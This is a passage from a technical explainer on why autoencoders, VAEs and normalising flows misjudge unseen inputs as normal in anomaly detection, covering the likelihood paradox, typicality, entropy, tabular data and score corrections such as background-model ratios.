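$$W_1 W_2 = I_{D \times D}.$$

This is a set of $D^2$ equations with only $2Dd$ unknown weights, so they conclude that no solution exists if $d < D/2$. Counting equations doesn't prove this, because the equations contain products of unknowns. But a stronger result follows from rank. Perfect copying is impossible whenever $d < D$, because the product of these matrices has rank at most $d$ and the identity matrix has rank $D$.

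The rebuttal covers only linear layers and a single path through the code, so it doesn't apply to networks with skip connections. Hanaoka and colleagues also point out that even a short code can in principle carry unlimited information if it is made of real numbers. More importantly, a network that copies 9s will fail as a detector of 4s, even if it can't copy everything. Cai and colleagues accept that autoencoders with short codes still reconstruct some abnormal regions, and the two-number code in the MNIST experiments shows that a network can fail to reject unseen classes even without a shortcut.

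One explanation is that the code carries more information than normal images need, and the surplus can describe abnormalities. The ideal code would carry just enough to describe a normal image. This assumes that an abnormal image is a normal one with something added, such as a lesion. The assumption suits X-rays better than digits, since a 9 is not a 4 with an extra part.

Their results do show that code length matters a great deal. On one set of chest X-rays, the AUROC was 0.605 with 128 numbers, 0.729 with 4 and 0.665 with 1. On one set of brain scans it was highest with 32 numbers, at 0.871, and dropped to 0.366 with a single number. In the experiments of Denouden and colleagues, the AUROC with 2 as the known digit fell from 0.900 with a 4-number code to 0.696 with 64 numbers, while with 1 as the known digit it stayed at 0.998 or above for every length. (They tested codes of up to 798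 numbers, but the layer before the code had only 98 outputs, so the longest codes could not carry much more than shorter ones.)

*MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of anomaly detectors for medical images, notes that researchers still find the best code length by relying on test results, which an engineer with only one class does not have.

### Shared features, simple inputs and small activations

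Another explanation, which Bouman and Heskes trace to work by Havtorn and colleagues on VAEs, is that known and unseen classes share low-level features. A network trained on 4s learns to draw straight strokes, corners and junctions in many positions. A 7 or a 9 consists largely of the same parts, so a decoder that can combine them freely enough can draw those digits too. Photographs of house numbers and trucks likewise share edges and patches of even colour. If this explanation is right, the model should be worst at rejecting classes built from familiar parts, and a short code should help only if it restricts how the parts can be combined.

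Simple inputs may also be easy to reconstruct whatever they show, because they have few details to get wrong. This would help to explain why An and Cho's detector accepted unseen 1s, which have less ink than other digits. In a VAE that Xiao and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, images of a single flat colour needed 2.49 bits per colour value, compared with 4.12 for ordinary test photographs. But in their VAE trained on clothing, flat images needed 4.21 bits and clothing only 3.20, so simplicity alone is not enough. These figures are likelihoods, which can be higher for unseen inputs than for familiar ones for other reasons too, but they suggest that an input has to be simple in a way that the decoder can reproduce.

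A narrower explanation concerns detectors that reconstruct a classifier's internal features instead of pixels. In *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhou (2022) notes that classifiers tend to produce smaller activations for unfamiliar inputs, and the same relative mistake gives a smaller error when the activations are smaller. If the network reconstructs the features (3, 4] as (3, 3), the squared error is 1, but if an unseen class produces (0.3, 0.4) and the network returns (0.3, 0.3), the error is only 0.01. Zhou therefore normalises the distance between the features and their reconstruction. This explanation applies to images only in part, for instance to faint digits whose pixel values are all low.

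These explanations are compatible, and each fits a different failure. Copying explains the results with skip connections, shared features fit the accurate reconstructions of house numbers, and simplicity fits those of unseen 1s.

### A range that is too wide or too narrow

Yamaç and colleagues describe unwanted reconstruction as one of two opposite failures in the model's learned range, the set of all outputs it can produce. If the range is too wide, it includes unseen classes, and the detector misses them. If it is too narrow, it leaves out parts of the known class, and the detector gives high scores to valid inputs.

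Suppose a known class in three dimensions has two sub-types, one lying along the $x$-axis and the other along the $y$-axis. Ideally, the network's range would contain only those two lines. But a linear network that can output (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) can also output their sum, (1, 1, 0), so its range must include the whole plane through both axes. It detects (0, 0, 1), which is off the plane, but reconstructs (1, 1, 0) with zero error, even though that point belongs to neither sub-type. Yamaç and colleagues call this failure join blindness, because the plane is the join of the two lines, the smallest flat space containing both. Only a nonlinear network can have a range consisting of just the two lines.

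The two lines are the best possible range among those that include the whole known class. Call the known class $U$ and suppose the range $T$ contains it. Every point of $U$ is then also a point of $T$, so for any input $s$,

$$\operatorname{dist}(s, T) \le \operatorname{dist}(s, U).$$

Adding points to the network's range can reduce the distance from an unseen input to that range but cannot increase it. The argument assumes that the network outputs the point in its range nearest to the input. Real autoencoders often don't, and their reconstruction error is then larger than this distance.

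The opposite failure occurs when the code is too short to describe everything. Suppose the known class has $M$ equally common sub-types. Each varies in some shared directions, with variance $\sigma_W^2$, and in some directions of its own, with variance $\sigma_C^2$. In the combined training set, the variance in a sub-type's own direction is only $\sigma_C^2 / M$, because the other sub-types do not vary in it. A linear autoencoder keeps the directions with the most variance, so it keeps the shared ones first if

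$$\sigma_W^2 > \frac{\sigma_C^2}{M}.$$

With three sub-types, a shared variance of 1 and an individual variance of 2, each individual direction counts for only 0.67 and ranks below the shared ones. A detector of 4s might therefore reproduce the long vertical stroke that all 4s have but lose the difference between open and closed tops. Yamaç and colleagues call this meet preference because the model favors directions where the sub-types meet.

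They checked the geometry on artificial data with two known sub-types:

| Model | Mean error, known class | Mean error, anomalies | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, range too wide | 0.143 | 0.136 | 0.456 |
| Nonlinear, close to the ideal range | 0.244 | 1.624 | 1.000 |
| Linear, range too narrow | 1.386 | 1.435 | 0.422 |

The two failures give almost the same AUROC but look very different on known-class data. An engineer can notice the narrow range from its high error on held-out examples. The wide range has the lowest error in the table, so judging models by how well they reconstruct the known class would favour it. (The third model does not test the claim about shared directions, because the two sub-types in this example have none.)

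Yamaç and colleagues also trained a two-stage autoencoder on the digits 4, 5 and 7 and used a threshold on reconstruction error to flag unseen digits. About 3 percent of held-out images of the known digits exceeded the threshold, compared with 97 percent of 2s, 88 percent of 8s and 58 percent of 6s, but only 12 percent of 1s and 10 percent of 9s.

The 1s and 9s seem to escape detection for different reasons. Comparing the codes before and after the second stage flagged 58 percent of the 1s, which fits the idea that a 1 lies within the first stage's overly wide range, among the known digits but not belonging to any of them. The same comparison flagged only 5 percent of the 9s. The team attributes this to the 9s being close to the known digits in pixel distance. If so, they would have low errors even with a perfect range. The team's proposed remedy trains the model to keep its output away from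 altered inputs. This narrows the range but does not change how the detector measures distance.

### Why blur lowers the error

The clearest reversal in their experiments involves blurred photographs. They measured reconstruction quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when the error is lower:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{(\text{largest pixel value})^2}{\text{mean squared error}}$$

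A rise of 10 decibels (dB) means the error is one tenth as large. The table shows how a VAE performed on 200 video frames at five levels of blur.

| Blur level | PSNR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.59 dB | |
| 0.2 | 29.11 dB | 0.355 |
| 0.4 | 30.84 dB | 0.217 |
| 0.6 | 32.85 dB | 0.111 |
| 0.8 | 35.22 dB | 0.053 |
| 1.0 | 37.01 dB | 0.035 |

At the strongest blur level, the PSNR was 9.42 dB higher than on sharp frames, so the error was about one ninth as large. The overall AUROC of 0.133 for blur is the average of these five results and two from another set of blurred photographs.

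A sharp photograph can be treated as a smooth image plus fine detail. If the VAE reproduces the smooth part and loses the detail, its squared error is roughly the sum of the squared detail over all pixels. Blurring removes detail before the image reaches the VAE. If it halves the strength of the detail everywhere, the error drops to a quarter. Noise and rain raise the error because they add fine detail that the VAE cannot reproduce. The VAE's AUROC for rain was 0.791.

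The VAE's learned range is too narrow for sharp photographs but happens to suit blurred ones. The team's plain autoencoder, whose code had three quarters as many numbers as the image, failed in the opposite way. It copied sharp and strongly blurred frames almost equally well, at 63.04 and 62.72 dB, and its AUROC at the strongest blur was 0.572.

The team tested the ready-made VAE from the image generator Stable Diffusion, without sampling. It was not a one-class detector, and they did not train it on their own clean photographs. They attribute its loss of detail to the VAE's regularisation of its code. Compression is at least as likely a cause, since the code has only one forty-eighth as many numbers as the image. A plain autoencoder with an equally short code might also reconstruct blurred photographs with less error than clean ones. The experiment shows that a blur reversal can be severe,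 but not that the prior or the sampling causes it.

### Searching a trained model for blind spots

Bouman and Heskes recommend checking a trained autoencoder for unwanted reconstruction before using it. They did this with a grid, which works for a code of two numbers. With 100 values per entry, a two-number code needs 10,000 images, but a 16-number code would need $10^{32}$. For longer codes they suggest an optimisation method instead. For a detector of 4s, the search could go as follows:

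1. Fix the novelty score and threshold that the detector will actually use. A blind spot for squared error may not be one for the negative ELBO.
2. Encode the training 4s and keep their mean codes $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_n$. Encode the held-out 4s as well, and measure how far each is from its nearest training code. Choose a distance $\delta$ that few of them exceed.
3. Generate starting codes in three ways: by drawing from the prior, by taking points between pairs of training codes, and by moving outward past the most extreme training codes. Draws from the prior alone would rarely test extrapolation.
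4. Decode each starting code $z$ into an image $f(z)$, pass the image back through the whole model, and compute its score $S$.
5. From the lowest-scoring codes, search for even lower scores by solving

$$\min_z\ S\big(f(z)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert z - \mu_i \rVert \ge \delta \ \text{ for every } i.$$

Projected gradient descent takes a small step that lowers the score. If the new code is too close to a training code, the method moves it back to the nearest allowed point.

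6. Look at every image that scores below the threshold. Some will be good 4s in an unusual style, which the detector should accept. The rest are blind spots.

Low scores alone mean little in this search because the decoder made the images and can usually reproduce them, so someone has to look at the images to find the bad ones. It also helps to record where in the latent space the bad ones came from. Adding the KL term to the score may be enough to reject them if most lie beyond the training codes, but probably not if most lie between training codes.

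The search covers only images that the decoder can generate, so it would not find the blur reversal. A second check damages real 4s step by step, for example by blurring or fading them, erasing strokes or adding noise. The score should rise as the damage increases. If it falls, the detector is rating the damaged 4s as less novel than clean ones. Blank images and single strokes are worth including because simple inputs often get low scores. Neither check requires examples from a real unseen class.

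The engineer should run both checks on the exact version of the model that will be deployed and repeat them after every retraining, because blind spots can appear or vanish within one epoch. Finding a blind spot proves that the detector can be fooled, and an attacker could run the same search to get a forged input accepted. A search that finds none is weaker evidence, because gradient descent may miss a small low-error area, and a real 9 can have a low error even if it shares a code with a normal-looking generated 4.

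## Why likelihood can rank unseen classes above the known one

A full likelihood score can rank unseen classes above the known one, even though it accounts for how unusual a code is, which squared error ignores. Training raises the probability of known-class images, and because probabilities sum to one, the probability of some other images has to fall. Nearly all possible images are static, so a model can take most of the probability away from static and still leave plenty for other classes.

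Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed how badly likelihood can fail as a novelty signal in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* Most of their experiments used Glow, a normalising flow. Flows are invertible networks that turn an image into a code of the same length, which makes the exact likelihood easy to calculate. They reported likelihood in bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a likelier image.

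A Glow model trained on Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures needed 2.958 bits per dimension for new clothing pictures and only 1.833 for MNIST digits. Over 784 pixels, the difference is 882 bits, so a typical digit is about $2^{882}$ times as likely under the model as a typical item of clothing. A model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs needed 3.464 bits per dimension for new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.389 for SVHN house numbers.

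The reversal went in one direction only, since a model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10. It was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models left it almost unchanged. VAEs and PixelCNN also gave higher likelihoods to the unseen dataset.

Xiao and colleagues later put figures on the effect for VAEs, again in bits per dimension:

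| Training set | Model | Own test images | Unseen dataset | Constant images | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | VAE | 3.20 | 2.18 (digits) | 4.21 | 8.89 |
| | Glow | 3.25 | 2.10 | 1.35 | 8.96 |
| | PixelCNN | 2.68 | 1.51 | 4.01 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 4.12 | 3.63 (house numbers) | 2.49 | 5.98 |
| | Glow | 4.05 | 2.65 | 0.76 | 9.38 |
| | PixelCNN | 3.57 | 2.39 | 0.85 | 10.17 |

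As a novelty score, the VAE's likelihood had an AUROC of 0.165 for clothing against digits and 0.161 for photographs against house numbers, so it ranked the unseen image above the known one in about 84 percent of pairs. All the models did recognise random noise as novel. On CIFAR-10, the VAE's average gap (0.49 bits) is much smaller than Glow's (1.40 bits). Xiao and colleagues suspect this is because a VAE's short code leaves out some of the image, while the other two models account for every pixel.

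Newer models have the same problem. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) trained a normalising flow by flow matching, a method also used in many image generators. Its likelihood had an AUROC of 0.105 when the model was trained on CIFAR-10 and the unseen images were house numbers, and 0.980 when the datasets were swapped.

Researchers have proposed at least six explanations. Some overlap, and several were worked out for flows and may not carry over to VAEs.

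### Data that sit inside other data

Nalisnick and colleagues started from the mean and variance of the pixels. Let $p^*$ be the distribution of the training data, $q$ that of the unseen data, and $p$ the model. If both datasets have the same mean $x_0$, a second-order Taylor expansion of $\log p$ around $x_0$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\big\},$$

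where the $\Sigma$ are covariance matrices and $\nabla^2 \log p$ is the curvature of the log-density. Around a peak the curvature is negative. If the unseen data also vary less, the product of the two negative quantities is positive, and the unseen data are likelier on average.

Suppose the model is a standard Gaussian, whose log-density has curvature −1 in every direction. If each pixel has variance 1 in the known class and 0.25 in the unseen one, the unseen class's average log-likelihood is higher by $\tfrac12 \times 0.75 = 0.375$ nats per pixel, or 294 nats over 784 pixels. (A nat is the unit of the natural logarithm, about 1.44 bits.)

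For constant-volume flows, which stretch or shrink space by the same factor everywhere, the team could work out the sign of the likelihood difference without knowing the trained weights. The variances of the house numbers, summed over all positions, are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 in the three colour channels, compared with 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. The formula multiplies each difference in variance by a squared quantity that depends on the weights, so under the formula no choice of weights can give CIFAR-10 the higher likelihood. The team concluded that the house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. As predicted, moving all of an image's pixel values towards mid-grey raised its likelihood.

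Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, object that the calculation ignores how pixels vary together. Including this can reverse the sign of the result. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have variance 1 and correlation 0.99 in the known class, and variance 0.5 and no correlation in the unseen class. Each pixel varies less in the unseen class, but a Gaussian with the known class's covariance gives that class an average log-likelihood about 24 nats lower, because its two pixels often differ by much more than they do in the known class.

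Real images can behave like this too. Just and Ghosal fitted a single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix to CIFAR-10. The average log-likelihood was about 5,060 for new CIFAR-10 images and −199,300 for house numbers, and the two sets separated perfectly. With clothing as the training data the AUROC against digits was 0.865. So a smaller variance per pixel does not by itself cause a reversal, and a much simpler model than Glow can avoid one. (They computed AUROC from a logistic regression fitted to the likelihoods with the correct labels. That method would hide a reversal, but here the averages confirm the direction.)

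The general expansion also holds for a VAE with a Gaussian decoder, but the result about the sign does not, since nobody has derived the curvature of a VAE's log-density in the same way.

### Typical sets

A high density at a point does not mean that samples fall near it. Consider a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, the size of an MNIST image. Its density is highest at the centre. The squared distance of a sample from the centre is a sum of 784 squared standard Gaussians, so it averages 784 with a standard deviation of about 40. Nearly all samples therefore lie in a thin shell between 26 and 30 units from the centre. The log-density falls by half the squared distance, which makes the centre

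$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 784 = 392 \text{ nats}$$

likelier than a typical sample. Almost no sample ever falls near it, because the region around the centre has so little volume.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that digits are to a clothing model what the centre is to this Gaussian. The typical set contains the inputs whose negative log-likelihood is close to its average, the entropy $H$:

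$$\big|-\log p(x) - H\big| \le \epsilon$$

A detector that rejects only low likelihoods accepts the centre, while a typicality test also rejects likelihoods that are too high. This proposal fits the observation that an all-black image had the highest density of all the inputs tried on a model trained on clothing images, yet the model never generated one. It also fits the observation that models trained on CIFAR-10 never generate anything that looks like a house number.

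If a VAE with a Gaussian decoder learns one shared variance equal to the average squared error per pixel, the squared-error term lowers the scores of the training images by exactly $D/2$ nats on average, where $D$ is the number of pixels. For MNIST-sized images, that is 392 nats. This penalty comes from fine irregularities that the decoder cannot reproduce. For an unseen image that has no such irregularities and that the decoder reproduces exactly, the penalty is zero, so this term puts the image 392 nats above the average training image.

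The team also tested a VAE trained on clothing by checking whether the average likelihood of a small batch was typical. With 25 images per batch, the test flagged 96 percent of digit batches and about 4 percent of clothing batches. With only two images per batch, it flagged 37 percent of digit batches. Much of the success with 25 images comes from averaging, which a detector can't do if it has to judge single images.

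Typicality doesn't explain every case. A PixelCNN trained on clothing gave printed letters almost the same range of likelihoods as clothing, and the typicality test flagged only 1 percent of the batches of letters, even with 25 images in each. The letters are typical by this definition even though they are an unseen class. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) adds that the thin shell is hard to generalise beyond simple cases such as independent components. For example, when Bomatter and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 photographs against house numbers, both the likeliest and the least likely images came from CIFAR-10. The known class was therefore spread widely and did not form a thin shell of likelihoods, and the typicality test ranked the plainest CIFAR-10 photographs among the most suspicious images.

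The argument is also incomplete, because it shows that an unseen class could have a higher likelihood than the known one, but not why this happens with images of digits and house numbers.

### Input complexity

A negative log-likelihood in bits is the length of the file that an ideal compressor based on the model would produce. Glow trained on clothing would compress a typical digit to about 1,440 bits and a typical item of clothing to about 2,320. This result is less surprising given that even a compressor designed for photographs of clothing will produce a small file from a few white strokes on black.

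Bomatter and colleagues credit Serrà and colleagues (2020) with showing that an image's likelihood is closely related to the size of its compressed PNG file. Bomatter and colleagues' own flow had the same bias, and gave the highest likelihoods to simple images with constant backgrounds. They also damaged CIFAR-10 test images and measured how well the likelihood could tell them from undamaged ones. The AUROC was 0.20 for Gaussian blur and 0.19 for reduced contrast, which both remove detail, and 1.00 for Gaussian noise, which adds it. Similarly, blur lowered the reconstruction error of Yamaç and colleagues' VAE, and noise raised it.

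Complexity also explains why the reversal goes in one direction. CIFAR-10 is more complex than house numbers, and clothing is more complex than digits.

However, in Xiao and colleagues' table, the VAE and PixelCNN trained on clothing both assigned lower likelihoods to constant images than to clothing, even though constant images are the simplest possible. Only Glow assigned them very high likelihoods. A VAE trained on clothing has mostly learned black backgrounds, so it may be poor at generating flat areas of other brightnesses.

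### Densities depend on coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that likelihood could fail even if the model matched the data exactly. A density is probability per unit of volume, and volume depends on how one writes down the data. If an invertible function $f$ rewrites each input $x$ as $f(x)$, the density changes to

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}.$$

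Suppose a pixel's brightness lies between 0 and 1, with 95 percent of values spread evenly over the dark half and 5 percent spread evenly over the bright half. The density is 1.9 for dark values and 0.1 for bright ones, so bright pixels look anomalous. If a new scale stretches the dark half over the range 0 to 0.99 and squeezes the bright half into 0.99 to 1, no information is lost and bright pixels are as rare as before. But their density is now 0.05/0.01 = 5, compared with 0.96 for dark ones, so a detector based on density would reject the dark pixels first.

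Le Lan and Dinh prove in general that, for any continuous score that stays above some positive number, an invertible change of coordinates can make the density at every point equal that score. Changing a single coordinate is enough. Typicality tests are also affected, because one such change makes the density uniform, so every point is equally typical. Le Lan and Dinh also show that a change of coordinates can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Training a model to produce standard Gaussian codes therefore doesn't solve the problem.

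One of their examples uses ordinary colour values. Almost all the pixels are near-black, in many slightly different shades, and about one in a thousand is white. The near-black shades take up a volume 1,000 times as large as the white ones, so the two groups have the same density. Neither a density threshold nor a typicality test would pick out the white pixels, which a person would notice at once. (The paper prints the share of white pixels as $1001^{-3}$, but the densities match only if it is 1/1001.) *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives further numerical examples in which a change of variables moves the anomalies into regions where the background is dense.

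The theorem covers a VAE with a Gaussian decoder, which outputs densities. It does not directly cover the VAEs in the experiments above, because both teams used categorical decoders. These output probabilities, which stay the same when the pixel values are relabelled. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge this limit, though they point out that someone still has to choose how finely to divide brightness into values. Their result rules out any general guarantee for density scores, but it is not evidence that pixel coordinates caused the reversal between clothing and digits. With categorical decoders, the cause must be something else.

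### Misestimation

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath take the opposite view, that the models are wrong. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) summarises their argument. No item of clothing is also a handwritten digit, so the true distribution of clothing pictures gives digits a probability of zero. A perfect model would do the same, so any model that assigns digits a high likelihood has failed to learn the distribution.

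Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even slight Gaussian noise to clothing pictures makes every image possible, so the two classes overlap. This is true but hardly matters in practice. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the squared distance from a digit to the nearest clothing picture is 20. That distance would reduce the digit's log-density by $20/(2 \times 0.01^2) = 100{,}000$ nats, compared with about 392 for an ordinary noisy picture of clothing. In pixel coordinates, a perfect model would still rank the digit far below the clothing.

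A small example in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) shows how a poorly fitted model can give unseen data a higher likelihood than the known data. If the data form two clusters, say at −1 and 1, the best single Gaussian has a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. Its density is highest at 0, where there are no data. A VAE can similarly give a high likelihood to a mixture of open and closed 4s whose code lies at the centre of the prior.

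*Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) attributes the errors in VAEs to the use of a single set of weights. Many different sets would fit the training images about equally well but could give different results on other images. This concern is reasonable, but Nalisnick and colleagues' five Glow models gave similar results and were all wrong, so their errors must have a common cause.

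The model's architecture may explain why unseen classes can rank above the known one. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem report that Kirichenko and colleagues found that flows learn generic image features, and that Schirrmeister and colleagues found that low-level features dominate the likelihoods of convolutional models. Just and Ghosal's results partly support this explanation. Their flow with fully connected layers ranked clothing, the known class, above digits with an AUROC of 0.918. But a much larger version reached only 0.735, even though it gave clothing a far higher likelihood than the smaller one did, and another flexible flow could not separate the two classes at all. Fitting the known class better therefore does not reliably fix the ranking. These experiments used flows and PixelCNN-type models. The closest evidence for VAEs is that they reconstruct unseen classes well.

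### Entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem offer a formula that connects complexity with misestimation. For any distribution $Q$ of test images and any model $p_\theta$,

$$-\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log p_\theta(x)] = \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, p_\theta) + H(Q).$$

The KL divergence measures how badly the model fits the test images. The entropy $H(Q)$ measures how varied they are, and no model can reduce it. A detector needs the KL divergence, but the average negative log-likelihood gives only the sum of the two. An unseen class therefore gets a higher average likelihood than the known one whenever its entropy is lower by more than its KL divergence is higher.

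The entropies of image datasets are unknown, but Nalisnick and colleagues' results give an upper limit for digits. A Glow model trained on digits needs 1.262 bits per dimension to encode new digits, so their entropy is no higher than that. The model trained on clothing needs 1.833 bits for digits, so at least 0.57 of those bits come from its poor fit. Suppose the true entropies are 1.2 bits for digits and 2.8 for clothing. Poor fit then adds 0.63 bits for digits and 0.16 for clothing, so the clothing model fits digits about four times as badly as clothing but still assigns them a much higher likelihood.

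The formula describes averages, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to draw a conclusion about single images. If the log-likelihood of a random unseen image exceeds that of a random known one by an average of four times the standard deviation of the difference, the unseen image ranks higher in at least 15 of every 16 pairs.

The formula holds for continuous and discrete data, so it applies to VAEs with either kind of decoder, though a VAE's ELBO adds one more penalty, the gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood. Because the formula is an identity, it also holds for models that rank the classes correctly, and it can't be the cause of a wrong ranking. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also concede that if the two classes do not overlap, a perfect model would make the KL divergence infinite, and no difference in entropy could offset that. Real models do not behave this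 way, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit may be part of the problem. The two explanations therefore work together, since poor fit keeps the KL divergence small enough for the entropy to determine the ranking.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested the role of entropy by adding Gaussian noise to images of house numbers and scoring them with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 or on photographs of faces. With hardly any noise the AUROC was very low, but above a standard deviation of about 0.01 it was close to 1, even though the noise did not meaningfully change what the images depicted. Noise changes the fit as well as the entropy, however, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. It also tested only flows.

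### Tables, where the reversal is rare

All of this evidence comes from images. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) looked for the reversal in 47 tabular datasets, whose rows are records such as measurements or transactions. They trained a simple flow called NICE on half of the normal records, then used its likelihood to score the other half and all the anomalies. They compared this method with 13 other detectors.

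The flow had the best average AUROC, 0.858. It scored below 0.6 on five datasets and below 0.5 on only one, yeast (0.465).

The team argues that a low AUROC alone doesn't prove that likelihood has failed, because the anomalies may be hard for any method to find. Their definition of failure is therefore relative. It requires that

- the share of comparison detectors with a higher AUROC than the flow exceeds a threshold $\beta$, and
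- the smallest lead among those detectors exceeds a second threshold $\gamma$.

No dataset met both conditions at any of the tested values of $\beta$ (8/13 to 12/13) and $\gamma$ (0.3 to 0.6). On yeast, seven of the 13 detectors beat the flow, one of them by only 0.0002, and eight of the 13 themselves scored below 0.5.

Comparing with other detectors is sensible, but the second condition is too strict. If a flow had an AUROC of 0.10, twelve other detectors had 0.95 and one had 0.11, the smallest lead over the flow would be 0.01. The definition would not count this as a failure, although the flow would rank 90 percent of the pairs wrongly. The team did reach the same conclusion using the average or the largest lead, since no detector's AUROC exceeded the flow's by more than 0.166 on any dataset. The count of one reversal in 47 is convincing even without the definition. However, the team chose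 each method's settings by its average AUROC over the same datasets, which an engineer with only normal records could not do.

They attribute the difference from images partly to tables having fewer dimensions, usually under 100, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. The number of dimensions matters because small differences in entropy add up over them. In the earlier Gaussian example, if the known class has variance 1 in every feature and the unseen class 0.25, the AUROC falls from 0.30 with one feature to 0.20 with two and 0.02 with ten.

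To test this, the team reduced images to a smaller number of roughly independent components and trained a flow on those. Going from 1,024 components to 30 raised the AUROC from 0.084 to 0.349 for CIFAR-100 photographs against house numbers, and from 0.121 to 0.471 for faces against house numbers. Using fewer dimensions weakened the reversal but never removed it. The number of dimensions magnifies a difference in entropy between classes but does not determine which class has more.

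The other reason is weaker correlation between features. Neighbouring pixels are nearly equal, while a patient's age is a poor predictor of their blood type, and flows seem to fail because they learn local pixel correlations instead of content. To measure correlation, the team divided each dataset's estimated intrinsic dimension by its number of features, so a lower ratio means stronger correlation. The ratio was 0.019 for MNIST and 0.004 for CIFAR-10, but 0.42 for a table of satellite measurements and 0.81 for one of waveforms. Of the 28 tables on which the flow did not finish in the top two, 82 percent had a ratio below 0.5. That figure means little without the same percentage for the other 19 tables, which the team does not give.

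The kind of anomaly probably matters too. NICE is a constant-volume flow, so Nalisnick and colleagues' expansion predicts a reversal whenever the anomalies have the same mean as the normal data and vary less. The near absence of reversals suggests that anomalies in tables seldom meet those conditions. Fraudulent payments and failing sensors tend to produce unusual values, while a house number is a plainer image than a photograph of a frog. A reversal could still occur in a table if the anomalies are plainer than the normal data, as when a sensor gets stuck on its average reading. The study did not include a VAE, so how often VAEs show the reversal on tabular data remains to be measured.

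## Correcting the score of a trained VAE

If a trained VAE scores unseen classes as normal, engineers can sometimes keep its encoder and decoder and compute a different score instead of retraining it. Some of these scores also use a second model.

Statistical theory identifies the best possible score. If $p_{\text{unseen}}$ is the density of the unseen inputs and $p_{\text{known}}$ that of the known class, it is

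$$S^*(x) = \log p_{\text{unseen}}(x) - \log p_{\text{known}}(x).$$

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applies to OOD detection, implies that no other score rejects more unseen inputs at the same false rejection rate. A VAE trained on 4s estimates only the second term. Using its likelihood alone treats the first term as a constant, as if every possible image were equally likely to appear as an unseen input. That assumption would be reasonable if the unseen inputs were static, but not if they were 9s or shoes. Two of the corrections replace the constant with a better guess.

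### Ratio to a background model

Ren and colleagues proposed training a second model that learns only the general pixel statistics of the known class. The score compares the two models:

$$S_{\text{BG}}(x) = \log p_{\text{background}}(x) - \log p(x)$$

One way to correct the VAE's score is to compare its likelihood for an image with that of a second model, called the background model. The background model is trained on the known images after a share of the pixels in each is replaced with random values, which damages the shapes but keeps some of the general statistics. If an image is likely only because it has a large black background, both models should give it a high likelihood and the effect should cancel. This method doubles the computation needed for training and requires two likelihood estimates for each test image.

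Xiao and colleagues tried replacing 10, 20 and 30 percent of the pixels and kept the best value for each dataset, which was 30 percent for clothing and 20 percent for CIFAR-10. An engineer who has only images of 4s has no direct way to tell which value is best.

The type of damage applied to the background model's training images matters even more. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, trained VAEs on CIFAR-10 and used photographs of faces as the unseen images, at brightnesses from 0.2 to 1.8 times the original. From the darkest faces to the brightest, the AUROC rose from 0.010 to 0.870 when the background model was trained on images with randomly replaced pixels, but fell from 0.941 to 0.004 when it was trained on blurred images. The subject of the photographs was the same, so the score mostly responded to brightness.

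### Subtracting the file size

Serrà and colleagues' correction uses an ordinary image compressor as the background model. If $L(x)$ is the size in bits of the compressed file, the score is

$$S_{\text{file}}(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x).$$

A compressor that reduces an image to $L$ bits implicitly gives it a probability of about $2^{-L}$, so this score is again a ratio of two likelihoods. It is meant to correct the bias towards simple inputs. For example, Glow trained on clothing needs about 1,440 bits for a digit and 2,320 for an item of clothing. If their PNG files took 1,300 and 2,900 bits, subtracting these would give scores of 140 and −580, and the digit would correctly rank as more novel.

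The correction needs no extra training, and compression is fast for small images. In *Unsupervised out-of-distribution detection by restoring lossy inputs with variational autoencoder*, Liu and Zeng (2023) scored 245 images per second with compression and 269 without it for images of 32 by 32 pixels. At 128 by 128 pixels, compression roughly halved the speed, from 109 images per second to 51. The method also needs a compressor suited to the data, which may not exist for sensor readings or survey records.

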